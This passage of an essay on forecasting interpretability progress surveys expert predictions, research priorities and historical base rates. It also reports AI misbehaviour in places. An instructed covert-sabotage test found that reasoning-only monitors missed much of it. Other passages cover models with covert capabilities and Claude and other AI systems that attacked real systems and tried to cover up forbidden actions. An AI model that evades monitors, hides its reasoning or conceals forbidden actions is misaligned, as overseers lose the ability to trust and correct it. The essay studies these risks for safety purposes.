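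The computation that produced that answer happened in the activations, so only interpretability could explain it. For now, such cases seem to be limited to easy questions. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning inside unrelated text when a task requires that reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, monitors that read only the reasoning missed much more of the sabotage than monitors that could also read the actions, and a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of it.

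OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Better behaviour probably explains much of the difference, but flags are harder to interpret when the model also leaves less evidence in its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

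Changes in architecture could widen the gap between interpretability and capability. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through some of the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read the steps at all. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. A looped network could have fewer distinct neurons for its size, which would make it easier to label them all, but its computation would be harder to trace because each neuron would take part in several rounds that are not written out as text.

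There are similar signs at Anthropic. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its safety case that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. According to Zvi, Mythos 5.2 shows stronger covert capabilities, though not strong enough for Anthropic to consider the safety case invalid.

### What better AI does for interpretability

Interpretability researchers use AI, so progress in capability also speeds up their work. Amodei describes how Anthropic had an AI system identify and label features on a scale that people could not manage. At ten minutes per feature, 30 million features would take a person about 2,500 working years. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for Mythos 5.2. If the model read 5,000 tokens of examples for each feature and wrote a 100-token label, each label would cost about 4.4 cents and all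 30 million about $1.3 million. A billion labels would cost about $44 million. Leading AI companies can afford that, so labeling is unlikely to limit coverage.

A stronger model can also test labels better. In the earlier example, a feature activated on "don't stop" and "can't stop" but received the label "stop". A weak model might test that label only on phrases like the ones that produced it, while a stronger one could write new sentences about bus stops and stop signs, find that the feature stays inactive, and propose a narrower label. A researcher can repeat this cycle thousands of times without reading any of the sentences.

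Circuits are harder to automate. In April 2025, Amodei expected a model to contain millions of them, and researchers had found only a small number by hand. An automated search can propose circuits quickly, but a small circuit with a high score may still describe a rule that the model doesn't use, as the experiments with pronouns showed. Someone still has to decide which further tests a circuit must pass, and a faster search doesn't help much with that decision.

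### Why checking limits the speed-up

Suppose an interpretability project takes 100 days. AI speeds up 80 percent of the work tenfold, but the other 20 percent is checking, which takes as long as before. The first part shrinks from 80 days to 8, and the whole project now takes 28 days:

speed-up = 1 / (0.8/10 + 0.2) ≈ 3.6

Even if AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could not exceed five. Making the checking twice as fast instead would help more, cutting the project to 18 days, a speed-up of about 5.6.

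AI may well speed up some of the checking. Zvi cites a comparison in which AI peer reviewers found more than half of the major errors in papers, while human reviewers found 27 percent, and the gap grew as models improved. He adds that this doesn't show the AI reviewers' findings are more useful. An AI checker may also make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the explanation. If an AI system gets 10 percent of its explanations wrong and an independent checker misses 30 percent of those errors, 3 percent of all the explanations are wrong and go unnoticed. If the checker is a copy of the same system and misses 80 percent, the figure is 8 percent.

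Direct tests of automated safety research are still small. Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers involved ten target failures and a comparison with 28 people. With so few failures, a system that succeeded on eight of ten, for example, could have a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. A comparison with people also depends on how much time and computing each side gets. A researcher can correct a failure by changing the training data without explaining the mechanisms behind it, so success at alignment research wouldn't necessarily raise coverage.

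### Is capability research speeding up more?

For capability research, Zvi reports that METR estimated AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. He also quotes a point estimate of 1.88, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. By the calculation above, AI would produce a factor of 1.9 if it made a little over half the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged.

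The estimate is for an unreleased internal model, so it doesn't apply exactly to Mythos 5.2, and Zvi suspects that METR could run only a limited number of tests. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development attributable to AI. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models.

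No comparable estimate seems to exist for interpretability. There is some reason to expect a lower one, because capability researchers can usually check a result by running a benchmark. METR found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 specifically on verifiable tasks. Anthropic reports that the model also solves a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. But in a biology exercise, Anthropic found that the model often overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. An automated interpretability researcher with the same weakness would produce many plausible explanations that people would then have to sort through.

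Suppose checking takes up 5 percent of the time in capability research and 20 percent in interpretability research, and the same AI makes everything else ten times faster. Capability research then speeds up 6.9 times, almost twice as much as interpretability research, which speeds up 3.6 times.

These shares are invented, and some interpretability work is easy to verify. For example, scoring a neuron's description takes no human judgement once researchers have settled on the test. Capability research also has its own bottleneck, since a large training run takes weeks however quickly someone writes the code. The argument is therefore suggestive at best, and it applies more to circuits than to labels.

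### More papers, and perhaps more understanding

Interpretability is attracting more research effort. By one count, about 100 interpretability papers appeared in 2025, 3.7 times as many as in 2024. Part of this increase reflects growth in AI research generally. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted 14,399 main papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024 and 19,800 in 2025, an increase of 38 percent. Relative to AI research overall, interpretability papers therefore increased about 2.7-fold, although the two counts may not cover the same venues.

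One year of rapid growth in a research topic is a poor guide to the next few. Khanbayov and Kurban found that some topics stay marginal for years and then surge, as papers on language models did, while others, such as reinforcement learning, grow steadily. They also tried to predict surges from publication patterns. When their method predicted a surge, it was right 27 percent of the time, compared with a base rate of 13.5 percent. For 2026 to 2028, it flagged topics including reasoning and AI agents, which are closer to capability research. It did not flag interpretability.

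The number of papers measures the effort going into the field, not how much of a network it has explained. A paper showing that dictionaries do badly in audits counts as much as one that introduces a better tool. Effort may also have diminishing returns. With dictionaries, ten times as much computing finds at best about four times as many concepts. If research effort worked the same way, 3.7 times as much of it would explain about 2.2 times as much. There is no strong reason to think it does, but it would be surprising if every additional paper explained as much as the last.

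### Are larger models easier to read?

The most hopeful argument for interpretability is Cammarata's claim that larger networks learn narrower neurons. The smaller image models he retrained had coarser neurons, which fits this claim. If he is right, models may become easier to interpret as they grow, and the small models that researchers studied first are the hardest to understand.

The 2026 neuron audit is weaker support, because it compares neuron poles in a new model with whole neurons in an old one. Amodei could also be right that larger models are more complicated, because a network can become harder to understand as a whole while each neuron becomes easier to read. Suppose researchers can label 70 percent of the neurons in a network of 1 million and 90 percent in a network of 10 million. The unlabeled share falls from 30 to 10 percent, but the number of unlabeled neurons rises from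 300,000 to 1 million.

Traces could get worse for a similar reason. If a computation passes through 10 neurons and each independently has a 70 percent chance of being readable, the chance that all 10 are readable is about 2.8 percent. If a larger network spreads the same computation over 40 neurons, each with a 90 percent chance, that falls to about 1.5 percent. Larger models may use shorter paths for some tasks, in which case traces would improve along with the labels.

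Researchers could easily test the claim about neurons by training models of several sizes on the same data with the same design, then asking judges who don't know the sizes to score the readability of random samples of neurons from each. The researchers would have to set the same limit on description length for every model and include weak activations as well as strong ones. If the share of readable neurons stayed level or fell as the models grew, that would refute the claim. If it rose while the share of traceable prompts fell, Cammarata would be right about neurons, but that would be of little help to anyone who needs to know how a large model reaches its decisions.

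### What is known about the ratio

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that interpretability is trailing capability. It sets Amodei's estimate of five to ten years for reliable interpretability against forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027. This is a good reason for concern about timing, but it compares expected dates rather than rates of progress. Interpretability could be improving faster than capability and still arrive too late if it started further behind.

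Nobody knows how fast researchers explain mechanisms, or how fast new ones appear, for any series of leading models. But researchers can compare the two rates without counting mechanisms. If they traced 25 percent of test prompts in one year's leading model and 20 percent in the next year's, by the same standard, the total to be explained would have grown 25 percent relative to the amount explained. Repeating one fixed test at every major release would provide the missing evidence. Standard interpretability benchmarks, which FAS has suggested the government develop, would make this easier.

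Until somebody does this, the evidence supports a different guess for each measure. Labels have a fair chance of keeping pace, because AI writes them cheaply and at least one large model seems no harder to label than GPT-2 XL. Tracing is more likely to fall behind, because checking a circuit is slow and the newest models do more of their work without writing it down.

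## Evidence from expert forecasts and research priorities

Forecasters have to rely partly on the judgement of interpretability researchers until someone runs the same test on several generations of models. Few of these researchers have given a forecast that includes a measure, a date and a probability. Others, including the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have shown what they expect by changing what they work on.

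### A goal for 2027 and a bet on the 2030s

In April 2025, Amodei stated a company goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, but he gave no probability of meeting it. He separately forecast that interpretability would mature in five to ten years, and said he would "bet strongly" on this if the field stays on its current trajectory. He compared the mature tool to an MRI scan, a checkup that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards.

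His optimism came mainly from the first circuit traces and from the auditing games that Anthropic had just run. He points out that a year earlier, researchers could not trace a network's reasoning or identify millions of its concepts.

The forecast is compatible with very different chances of success by the end of 2030. Suppose "strongly" means 85 percent by April 2035. If success is equally likely at any time between April 2030 and April 2035, and impossible earlier, the chance by the end of 2030 is about 11 percent. If the hazard rate was instead constant from the day he wrote, it would be about 0.19 a year, and the chance of success between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 would be about 53 percent. The first reading is closer to his wording, so even this well-known optimist probably expects the mature tool to arrive after 2030.

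Amodei has a stake in his forecast. Anthropic invests in interpretability startups and plans to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations for decisions. He also uses his essay to recruit researchers and argue for export controls on chips. Both appeals are most persuasive if interpretability is likely to succeed but could come too late, which is roughly what he predicts.

### Why Nanda expects gaps

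One reason Neel Nanda gives in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) is that it is extremely hard to prove a negative. Researchers can find evidence of deception, but if they find none, they can't easily tell whether the model is honest or they missed something. For example, understanding 99.9 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons would leave about 307 unexplained, and Yavuz found that as few as four neurons can redirect an answer.

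If researchers really understood 99.9 percent of a network, they might get around this by building a new one from only the parts they understood. The new network couldn't use a mechanism hidden in the missing 0.1 percent. However, it would have to remain capable enough to be useful, and current explanations aren't nearly good enough for that. Harmless-looking parts could also combine into something harmful, so leaving out the unexplained parts wouldn't guarantee safety.

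Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025 and summarised Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. This forecast has a rough probability but no date. It is also compatible with plenty of progress, because Nanda still considers interpretability one useful tool among several.

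As the head of an interpretability team, he has little to gain from lowering expectations for the field, which makes his pessimism more credible. But his team has since given up the ambitious aim, so he now has some interest in that decision being right.

Chris Olah's worry about "dark matter" also runs against his own interest, since he co-founded Anthropic and leads its best-known line of interpretability research. In the remark quoted by Hyperdimensional, he warns of a possible ceiling but gives no deadline or probability. The persistent errors in feature dictionaries are consistent with his warning, but nobody can judge whether he is right without first agreeing on what would count as unobservable.

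### Optimism at Goodfire

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, believes researchers can build the tools they need before companies widely deploy superintelligent models. He doesn't give a year or a probability, and he says success is not guaranteed.

One of Ho's better arguments is that networks seem to organise what they learn in ways that people can recognise. Goodfire recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Ho also expects methods that improve with more computing to do well here, as they have elsewhere in machine learning. A serious objection is that larger dictionaries improved with more computing but did little for audits.

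Ho also argues that the field has barely started. His best guess in 2025 was that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. A small field can grow quickly, but he lists several problems that more staff alone may not solve, including how attention works, how a network's representations relate to its computations, and how to find circuits at scale. He says these need breakthroughs, so his forecast is closer to a series of sudden advances than to steady gains.

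Nick Cammarata, Ho's colleague, is the most optimistic about timing. In passages that Zvi quotes, he suggests that interpretability may be far more tractable than people assumed, "possibly in the near term". He also raises the idea that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what researchers need, but calls it "highly speculative". Goodfire has more at stake commercially than anyone else discussed here because interpretability is its whole business. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026).

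### A scenario in which lie detection waits until 2035

In the published scenario *AI 2040*, AI systems have advanced interpretability far enough by 2035 that researchers can often tell whether a model is honest or lying, and can sometimes trace what led to its decision. At that point in the scenario, interpretability starts to work much better than watching how a model behaves.

The commentator 1a3orn objects that this is too late, given the rest of the story. By 2033, AI has replaced so much human labour that only half of Americans have jobs. An AI workforce that capable should have transformed interpretability research first. The scenario also has hostile AI systems around 2031 that people discover only afterwards, so its plot depends partly on interpretability arriving late.

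A second objection is that the field is young. The term "mechanistic interpretability" dates from about 2020, so the wait from 2026 to 2035 would be longer than the field's whole history. 1a3orn expects growth in human effort alone to produce between 1.5 and 6 times as much progress in the next three years as in all the years before. With help from AI, 1a3orn expects 4 to 80 times as much.

These ranges are easier to compare with other forecasts when converted to yearly growth rates. If the next three years produced four times as much progress as has been made so far, the total would be five times as large.

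| New progress in three years, relative to all earlier progress | Growth in the total | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.5-fold | 36% |
| 4 times | 5-fold | 71% |
| 6 times | 7-fold | 91% |
| 80 times | 81-fold | 333% |

In the earlier outpacing example, the number of mechanisms in the leading network grew by 78 percent a year. If "progress" means the number of mechanisms explained, the low end of 1a3orn's forecast with AI assistance would be slower than that growth, and the high end would be much faster. The forecast is very optimistic about effort and results, but it doesn't settle whether interpretability will keep up with capability.

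There is good evidence that AI now does much of the work in AI research. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from essentially none in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work. If 1 percent of them worked on interpretability, they would outnumber the world's full-time interpretability researchers two to one, by Ho's estimate.

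But an agent is not equivalent to a researcher, and Anthropic's figures cover all its research and development. Even with thousands of agents, the time needed to check explanations could slow interpretability. One reader found the objection reasonable but was less optimistic than 1a3orn. If the rest of the scenario happens, this reader expects methods that examine a model's internals to be modestly useful in 2029 and very useful in 2035.

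Lie detection could also arrive late because the task is poorly defined. *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp*, a reply to Amodei by a software engineer who describes himself as a layman in the field, argues that there may be no single internal signal for lying. A model needs computation to keep track of its own lies, and an equally capable model might not track them. The engineer also asks whether a detector could distinguish a model planning a crime from one thinking about a crime in order to prevent it. The distinction matters most for AI systems that supervise other AI systems, since they would have to think about bad behaviour constantly.

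Overall, 1a3orn's argument about consistency is the stronger one. A world with enough AI labour to replace half the workforce would probably have useful interpretability tools within a couple of years, if it didn't have them already. But the objection is mostly about the order of events, so it supports an early date for those tools only if AI capability also arrives early.

### What a change of priorities reveals

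Researchers have limited time, so their choice of projects is some evidence of what they expect, but different expectations can lead to the same choice. Suppose a full explanation of neural networks would be worth 100 units, and a team thinks ambitious research has a 20 percent chance of producing one. A practical project would reliably be worth 15. The team chooses the ambitious research because its expected value is 20. It would choose the practical project instead if it put the chance of success below 15 percent, valued a full explanation at less than 75, or valued the practical project at more than 20.

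| What changes (illustration) | Ambitious research | Practical project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 |
| Pessimism: the chance of success falls to 10% | 10 | 15 |
| Urgency: success has only a 60% chance of coming in time to matter | 12 | 15 |
| Opportunity: better tools make the practical project worth more | 20 | 25 |

A team's move to practical work is weak evidence of pessimism unless the team explains its reasons, because teams can also make that move in response to encouraging results about what interpretability can already do.

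### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025). The team now chooses problems that it must solve for artificial general intelligence to go well, and for which its skills give it an advantage. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems with checkable results. For example, a team worried about hidden objectives could plant secrets in a model and count how many each method recovers.

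The team is willing to use methods that aren't mechanistic at all, and it urges other researchers to join it. It thinks the field would benefit if more researchers who share its goals worked this way, though it doesn't say that everyone should.

Pessimism and urgency both seem to have contributed to the team's pivot. Nanda had already said that he saw no path to deep and reliable understanding, and the new criterion ties research to the arrival of AGI. Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent most of 2024 studying, were also a major reason. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that the team had a metric to improve for how well a dictionary could reconstruct a model in an interpretable way. They couldn't tell from it whether the technique was useful, and he doubts that he learned much in the first half of 2024.

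The 45 percent figure that may appear beside the team's post comes from the prediction market Manifold. It is the estimated chance that the post will rank among the top fifty of 2025, so it doesn't measure whether the approach will work.

### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's studies of large dictionaries and weight-sparse models, defends the ambitious aim. Some of the best evidence for it comes from his own work, in which a bracket circuit in a weight-sparse model let researchers predict a mistake that dense models also made. No proxy task would have suggested looking for that mistake. But the aim is still far off, because nobody has yet made a capable model that readable.

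Gao supports full understanding, but he isn't enthusiastic about every claim to have achieved it. One observer whom Zvi quotes lists him among the researchers who thought Cammarata's October essay was merely fine.

An Alignment Forum commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed their theories. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might have worked on something else.

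This is a good reason for some researchers to keep working on basic theory, but it doesn't help decide how many should. Newton also spent years on alchemy, and excusing ambitious research from predicting its uses would have protected that work too. The argument also depends on having enough time. If the most dangerous systems arrive by 2030, a theory that takes twenty years to become useful will not help with them.

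*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that pure research is hard to sell when timelines are short, but objects to the hybrid approach of using interpretability tools and judging them by whether a chosen metric improves. A probe can detect harmful prompts almost perfectly without revealing how the model works, so a team that rewards only the score risks ending up with good detectors and no better understanding. That may be acceptable for catching known problems, but the choice of proxy task matters a great deal for anticipating new ones, because a task built from known problems can't show whether a method would find an unfamiliar one.

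The pragmatic side seems right that an ambitious project should have to pass some external test, since dictionary-learning researchers went a long time without one. The test could be scientific, such as predicting a surprising failure, rather than an immediate safety benefit. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that only 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability, so the field was in little danger of losing all its ambitious research.

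### Anthropic changes its priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar one. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts produce behaviour. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The post is dated 3 December 2026, so that range ends in June 2028.

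The team now concentrates on monitoring misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research into how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail. This is still interpretability, but progress would raise detection share much more than concept share or trace share.

Lindsey's first reasons are about why interpretability is needed, not whether it is feasible. One is the fear that models will become harder to monitor from their written reasoning. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions forbade. Investigators want to know why the model acted as it did, and they may not be able to learn this from its outputs. Anthropic has already used interpretability in public reports on several of these incidents.

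Anthropic as a whole was also treating safety as more urgent. Three days earlier, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

New methods probably also made practical work more attractive than it had been when dictionaries were the main tool. Anthropic's interpretability page features projects including natural language autoencoders, the global workspace study and research on emotion concepts, all of which describe what a model represents without first listing all its parts. The first two had already produced results useful in audits.

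So Anthropic's shift is good evidence of urgency and weaker evidence of pessimism, though it still suggests that the team doesn't expect full decomposition to pay off soon. If the team thought it was a year away from explaining most of a leading model, it probably wouldn't have changed direction, because a complete explanation would help with every problem Lindsey lists.

The shift also affects progress directly. Anthropic trained the largest published dictionaries and developed the circuit-tracing method behind the best estimate of trace share. If it puts less effort into this work, the coverage measures based on it will probably rise more slowly, even if the rest of the network is no harder to explain. Other groups could make up for this, and Goodfire has the money and motive to try.

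### How the earlier predictions have fared

Most of these forecasts are still open, and several are too vague ever to be graded.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Stated confidence | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | April 2025 | 2027 | None, as it was a goal | Not met on public evidence |
| An "MRI" reliably diagnoses very advanced AI | April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | Would "bet strongly" | Open |
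| No path to deep, reliable understanding | July 2025 | None | "Probably" | Consistent with results so far |
| Tools arrive before superintelligence is in wide use | 2025 | None | Belief, no probability | Open |
| Researchers can often tell whether an AI is lying | By mid-2026 | 2035 | None, as it was a scenario | Open |
| 4 to 80 times as much progress as in all earlier years | Mid-2026 | 2029 | An expected range | Open, with no agreed measure |
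| Interpretability work affects AI safety within 18 months | December 2026 | June 2028 | "Likely" | Open |

Anthropic has almost certainly missed Amodei's 2027 goal if "by 2027" means the start of the year, but it has a year left if the phrase means the end. The internal tools in AuditBench were far from reliable, and Anthropic's newer methods have had both successes and clear misses in its own audits. Lindsey writes of the need to improve, evaluate and deploy methods for monitoring a model's internals, which suggests that a reliable detector is not yet in place.

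Anthropic could still meet the goal on a loose reading, either by counting any problem that interpretability helped to diagnose or by measuring "most" against a list of problems that its tools are good at finding. A stricter reading would require investigators to reliably find more than half the kinds of problem in a varied test, and to do clearly better than they would by chatting with the model. Success by that standard looks unlikely by the end of 2027.

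Anthropic has written a much more testable goal for another part of its safety work. In February 2026, it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined by 1 January 2027. It also promised a report and attached a statement of "moderate confidence" to the goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the goal was completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, and red-teaming may be easier to plan than interpretability research. But the goal shows that a company can be precise even about work it describes as a research problem, and the 2027 interpretability goal would be far more informative if it were written the same way.

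The hopes of 2023 have held up worst. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how the first successful dictionaries raised hopes that scaling them up might reveal the circuits behind moral reasoning, or even help to solve alignment. Tens of millions of dollars in funding followed. By 2024 and 2025, methods that worked on small models were performing poorly on real ones, and simpler tools usually did as well at tasks such as lie detection. These hopes had no deadlines, so they can't strictly count as failed forecasts, but anyone who relied on them would have expected dictionaries to achieve much more than they did.

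The layman's reply to Amodei has held up somewhat better. It predicted that developers would give up legible reasoning because models get right answers more easily when they don't have to explain them. GPT-6 Astra's shorter and less monitorable reasoning fits that prediction, although its actions became easier to monitor. The post also predicted that interpretability would speed up capabilities more than safety, but there is little evidence either way.

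Expert opinion has also changed direction several times in a few years. Amodei felt close to "cracking interpretability in a big way" during a period that Astral Codex Ten describes in retrospect as one of confusion and misery. He had just seen Anthropic's circuit traces, while researchers elsewhere were reacting to results in which dictionaries did worse than probes. Cammarata left interpretability as a pessimist and became one of its greatest optimists after studying the neurons again. These are reasonable responses to new evidence, but they suggest that a forecast often reflects the last result the forecaster saw up close. A prominent researcher's change of mind is therefore not a good reason to move far towards any scenario.

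These forecasts are also less independent than the number of names suggests. Amodei, Olah and Lindsey all work at Anthropic, and Ho and Cammarata work at Goodfire. Nanda's pessimism and DeepMind's change of plans largely reflect the same experience. The forecasts are closer to three opinions than to six, and each opinion comes from an organisation that has already invested in the approach it supports.

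## How to weigh the scenarios against each other

Expert opinion can't settle which scenario is most likely, so forecasters can start with a base rate, meaning how often similar outcomes occurred in comparable technologies and sciences. They can then adjust it as evidence about interpretability comes in.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives. The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. For example, a trend that stands at 600 units and rises by two units a year would take 100 years to reach 800. If someone reaches 800 in five years, the jump came 95 years early. The researchers call a jump large if it came at least 100 years early, and robust if it clearly breaks with the earlier trend.

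AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them, or 32 percent. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph, caused all of these jumps. But AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

Some of the trends run for centuries, so 32 percent isn't the chance of a jump by 2030. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives two rates that are easier to use. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies a chance of about 0.4 percent over four years. The rate per new reading was 1.4 percent, which implies a chance of about 5.5 percent over four yearly readings. The yearly rate is probably too low for a young, fast-growing field, because it includes long periods in which little happened. The rate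 per reading depends on how often someone takes a reading. Neither rate is clearly right, but both suggest that large jumps are uncommon.

The size of the jump also depends on the speed of ordinary progress. The breakthrough in the earlier step-change example equals 20 years of ordinary progress, too few to count as large. Including robust jumps of 10 to 100 years would raise the study's count from 14 to 20. If coverage were already rising by 10 points a year, a jump from 10 to 100 percent would equal only nine years of progress and wouldn't count under either threshold. The study's two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years, although the image-recognition trend covered only two years of earlier progress.

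AI Impacts found at least one jump, robust or not, in 13 of the 16 trends for product features, such as the size of ships, but in only two of the six trends for how well a product did its main job, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day. Label share is more like a product feature, and detection share is closer to a measure of how well the main job is done. Given the small sample, this is weak evidence that a jump is more likely in label share than in detection share.

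A sudden advance can be limited to a narrow range of tasks. In 1858, according to Grace, the telegraph could send a 98-word message across the Atlantic in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Interpretability researchers could likewise get suddenly better at labeling single neurons but remain slow at tracing long computations.

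### How long an insight takes

Interpretability may need a theory more than a better tool, in which case mathematics is a closer comparison. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that the time to resolve them fits a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, a given conjecture has about a 2.3 percent chance of being resolved within four years.

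Any one of several breakthroughs might be enough. With ten independent candidates of this difficulty, the chance of at least one in four years is about 21 percent. If progress needed two particular insights, the chance of getting both in that time would be about 0.05 percent. The half-life is also uncertain, because people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, and famous problems may be unusually hard.

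AI could make the historical rate a large underestimate of future progress. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many mathematicians see a phase transition in what AI can do in their field. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that its then unreleased model Astra had made ten more mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. If conjectures were resolved at ten times the historical rate, the chance of resolving a given one within four years would rise to about 21 percent. However, mathematicians can check a proof line by line, while interpretability researchers have no test of an explanation that is as decisive.

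### Falling productivity and steady progress

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns to research comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an output by the number of researchers working on it. By this measure, productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year for computer chips, about 5 percent for crop yields and around 10 percent for the average firm. Doubling the density of chips takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

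Chip density nevertheless kept doubling about every two years for nearly half a century, because the number of researchers grew quickly enough to compensate. If interpretability followed the same pattern, research effort would have to grow by about 7 percent a year to keep the growth rate constant. The 3.7-fold rise in interpretability papers in 2025 far exceeds that, though it can't continue for long. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that productivity in chip research may have fallen so fast because effort rose so sharply.

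The result is less relevant to coverage than it appears, because their definition measures productivity by percentage growth. Exponential growth can become harder to sustain even while coverage rises by the same number of percentage points each year. Going from 10 to 20 percent coverage is growth of 100 percent, while going from 40 to 50 percent is growth of 25 percent. In the linear example with a constant number of researchers, productivity would therefore fall by three-quarters between 2027 and 2030, even though each researcher explained as much of the network as before.

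Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question whether ideas are getting harder to find. In 45 years of data on US firms, average patents per unit of research input rose, but firms' average growth fell after controlling for patents. Interpretability could follow the same pattern if researchers produced ever more labels without tracing many more computations. Overall, the economic evidence gives some support to diminishing returns per researcher but very little information about whether coverage has a ceiling.

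### Protein structure: a jump on a fixed test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years, research groups try to predict the shapes of proteins from their chains alone in a community test called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes are still unpublished, and independent assessors score the predictions.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that the trend line for the best scores on the hardest proteins rose from just above 60 in 2018 to about 85 in 2020. A score above 50 usually means that the overall fold is right, and experimental error limits scores to around 90. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 produced most of the gain, but other groups also improved substantially. The proteins changed from round to round, but the scoring method and blind assessment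 stayed the same, so a looser standard couldn't have caused the jump.

CASP also shows how experts can mistake the limits of a method for the limits of a field. In 2008, the organisers added a category for refining predictions because they believed methods that learn from data could never reach atomic accuracy without help from physics. The 2020 results suggest they were wrong. A limit on current interpretability methods could also prove temporary.

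The comparison has limits. Laboratories can measure a protein's true shape, but nobody has a list of a language model's true mechanisms. Proteins also don't become more complicated every two years, as leading models may. And the jump was narrow, since predictions of how several proteins fit together improved little in the same round. CASP is good evidence that hard scientific problems can see sudden jumps in progress, but we can't use it to estimate how often they happen, because it is famous for having had one.

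### A complete map of a worm's nervous system

In 1986, researchers published the first complete map of the connections in an animal's nervous system, that of the worm *C. elegans*. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) explains that they wanted to begin to understand how a nervous system creates behaviour. The worm looks like an easy case because it has only 302 neurons.

Almost 40 years later, the functions of 26 of the worm's 46 classes of interneuron were still largely unknown, as Emmons reports in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (2024). Interneurons connect other neurons, and most both gather signals and spread them widely. Almost all of the worm's neurons have several functions. Biologists know most about the circuits for which they have good behavioural tests, such as the circuits for navigating by smell and taste.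 *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

In *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) conclude that brain maps are necessary but not sufficient for understanding a brain. A map shows a single moment and omits the strength of each connection and the chemical state of the cells. They compare brain maps with genome sequences, which changed how biologists work because many kinds of research could build on them.

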